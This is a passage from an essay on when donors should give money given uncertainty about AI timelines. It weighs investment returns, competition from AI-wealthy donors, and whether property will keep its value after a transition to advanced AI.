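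Their advice therefore depends on the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent a takeover and can start now should focus on short timelines. Funders with the same aim should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it takes time to turn money into good projects. People trying to improve a future without a takeover should tentatively plan for timelines of ten years or more.

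The numbers are flimsy, since Taylor and MacAskill say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. The ranking of 2045 depends heavily on their view of a Chinese lead, and someone who trusted the American government less would reach a different answer. Their definition is more useful than the numbers, because a donor can apply it herself by multiplying a timeline's probability by her leverage in it.

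Suppose the donor gives the three scenarios probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and uses Taylor's values for the future. A researcher who could remove twice as much risk in the 2027 scenario as in either of the others should give that scenario 32% of the weight when choosing her work. A funder who could remove only half as much in 2027 should give it 11%. These weights apply to T, the transition effect. To value lower rents or fewer malaria deaths before the transition, the donor should keep using the original probabilities.

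### Investing for five years

Suppose a dollar given today does one unit of good. The donor could instead invest it for five years at 7% a year, turning it into $1.40. If the transition comes before the five years are up, she tries to give the money away at once. She sees a 30% chance that a dollar will then still do as much good as it does today, and a 70% chance that it will do none.

At an arrival rate of 10%, there is a 61% chance that she completes the five years, which contributes 0.85 units. In the other 39% of cases, the dollar has grown to about $1.17 on average when the transition comes. It then has a 30% chance of being useful, which adds 0.14 units. Waiting is therefore worth 0.99 units, about the same as giving now.

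| Arrival rate | Ordinary 7% return | Money grows tenfold if the transition comes first | Tenfold growth, but each dollar then does a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.26 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| 10% a year | 0.99 | 2.03 | 0.97 |
| 20% a year | 0.74 | 2.41 | 0.71 |

Short timelines favour giving now if investments earn an ordinary return, but waiting if they grow tenfold. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss an argument for waiting that centres on such high returns. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times and that the market hasn't priced this in. They would spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when charities could hire AI workers instead of searching for people who are hard to find.

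A reader of the reply on Manifund's site doubted that anyone can count on such returns, and suggested that people who can should start a trading firm. The objection has some force, because if a set of shares is priced for an expected return of 40% over five years, the price implies at most a 14% chance of a tenfold rise. The donor who thinks the chance is 39% might be right, but she is betting against many people who study these companies for a living. AI shares could also crash if the transition doesn't come, a possibility the table leaves out.

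In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) raises the objection behind the last column. Other donors who expect the transition already hold AI shares, and many with wealth tied up in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give it away. A donor who could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding with $1 billion might later have $10 billion when donors give $1 trillion a year, so that donor's share would fall from 50% to 1%. Impact may not be exactly proportional to share, but the objection is strong for AI safety, which donors with AI wealth are especially likely to support.

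According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor give about 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30–50% would be better, because new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust. MacAskill partly shares this worry. He says his argument might fail if philanthropy can grow only through slow, real-world learning that AI can't speed up. He also thinks the best option will often be to spend now on becoming able to give more, and faster, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do much of this.

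In a comment on Carol N's post, another reader quotes Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz expects that by the time the money has grown, people will either have lost control or have more funding than they need. Carol N attributes the dispute to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. He therefore cares relatively more about which of these futures we get than about survival, and there may be more chances to influence that during the explosion.

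Savers can also change their minds about giving. If there were a 5% chance each year that the donor did so, the 0.99 in the table would fall to about 0.78. MacAskill and Davidson suggest handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. That makes sense, because a small donor can put all her money into today's best projects, while a billionaire would soon run out of them.

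### What money might buy afterwards

The 30% in the example depends on what happens to property. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital will matter more than ever. Until now, machines have needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when the rich bought more machines, the return on them fell and wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, buying more of them will no longer have this effect. Trammell and Patel argue that unless governments around the world tax capital heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and especially to those who save the most.

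In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that such arguments fail to separate several assumptions, including those about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

Even if Trammell and Patel are right, modest savings won't make the donor powerful. If everyone earned the same return, her share of the world's wealth would stay as small. It might shrink, because the fastest-growing companies may be open only to large private investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They also note that share prices may fall even as dividends rise, which would hurt someone who planned to sell everything at the transition and give away the proceeds.

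Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* lists reasons why wealth might lose its power. AI might kill everyone. It might be benevolent and powerful enough to even out wealth, though the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, doubts this because companies and governments will want AI to obey them. He finds it "pretty likely" that voters would tax immortal, idle billionaires until their fortunes shrank. There might also be almost nothing left worth buying except prestige goods, such as old works of art.

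The donor could get her 30% by multiplying an 85% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, a 70% chance of keeping her money and a 50% chance that it can still help someone as much as it does now. But these chances aren't independent. If a government taxed away her savings and shared them out, it would do some of the giving she had planned. If nobody shared the wealth, she would keep her money and many people would need it.

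Caleb Maresca makes that second case for saving in a reply to ScienceMon (2025), *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, arguing that billions of people might be out of work with no savings, and that animals might still need help even if AI went well for humans. Cook, who built the spending model for health and animal welfare funders, replied in the same discussion that capital probably won't be useful. He thinks the most likely outcome is that AI disempowers or kills people, and that a good outcome might be too strange for today's property claims to matter much.

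### A transition that lasts years

The donor could also save money to spend during the transition instead of after it. Jackson Wagner, another participant in ScienceMon's discussion, expects a period in which roughly human-level AI is changing the economy quickly but ordinary people can still influence the outcome. Donors would probably have more money then and could see more clearly what needed funding. They would also have more competition, because other people would have noticed AI too.

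How much this helps depends on how long the period lasts. If it lasts three years, a donor could watch the first year, fund several groups and give more to the ones that did well. If it lasts three months, a new charity might still be setting up when it ends. Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly after automation if automation comes later, so money saved for the transition is most likely to be useful on medium or long timelines. A transition in 2027 would leave a donor little time to invest and perhaps little time to spend.

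Some work would take too long even in a three-year transition. One reader of Carol N's post mentions growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wants both done well before AGI because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as it approaches. A donor who saves could pay for projects like these now and keep the rest of her money for work that AI may soon make cheaper. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* recommends that she redo the calculation before each gift, since every year without a transition changes the probabilities for later years.
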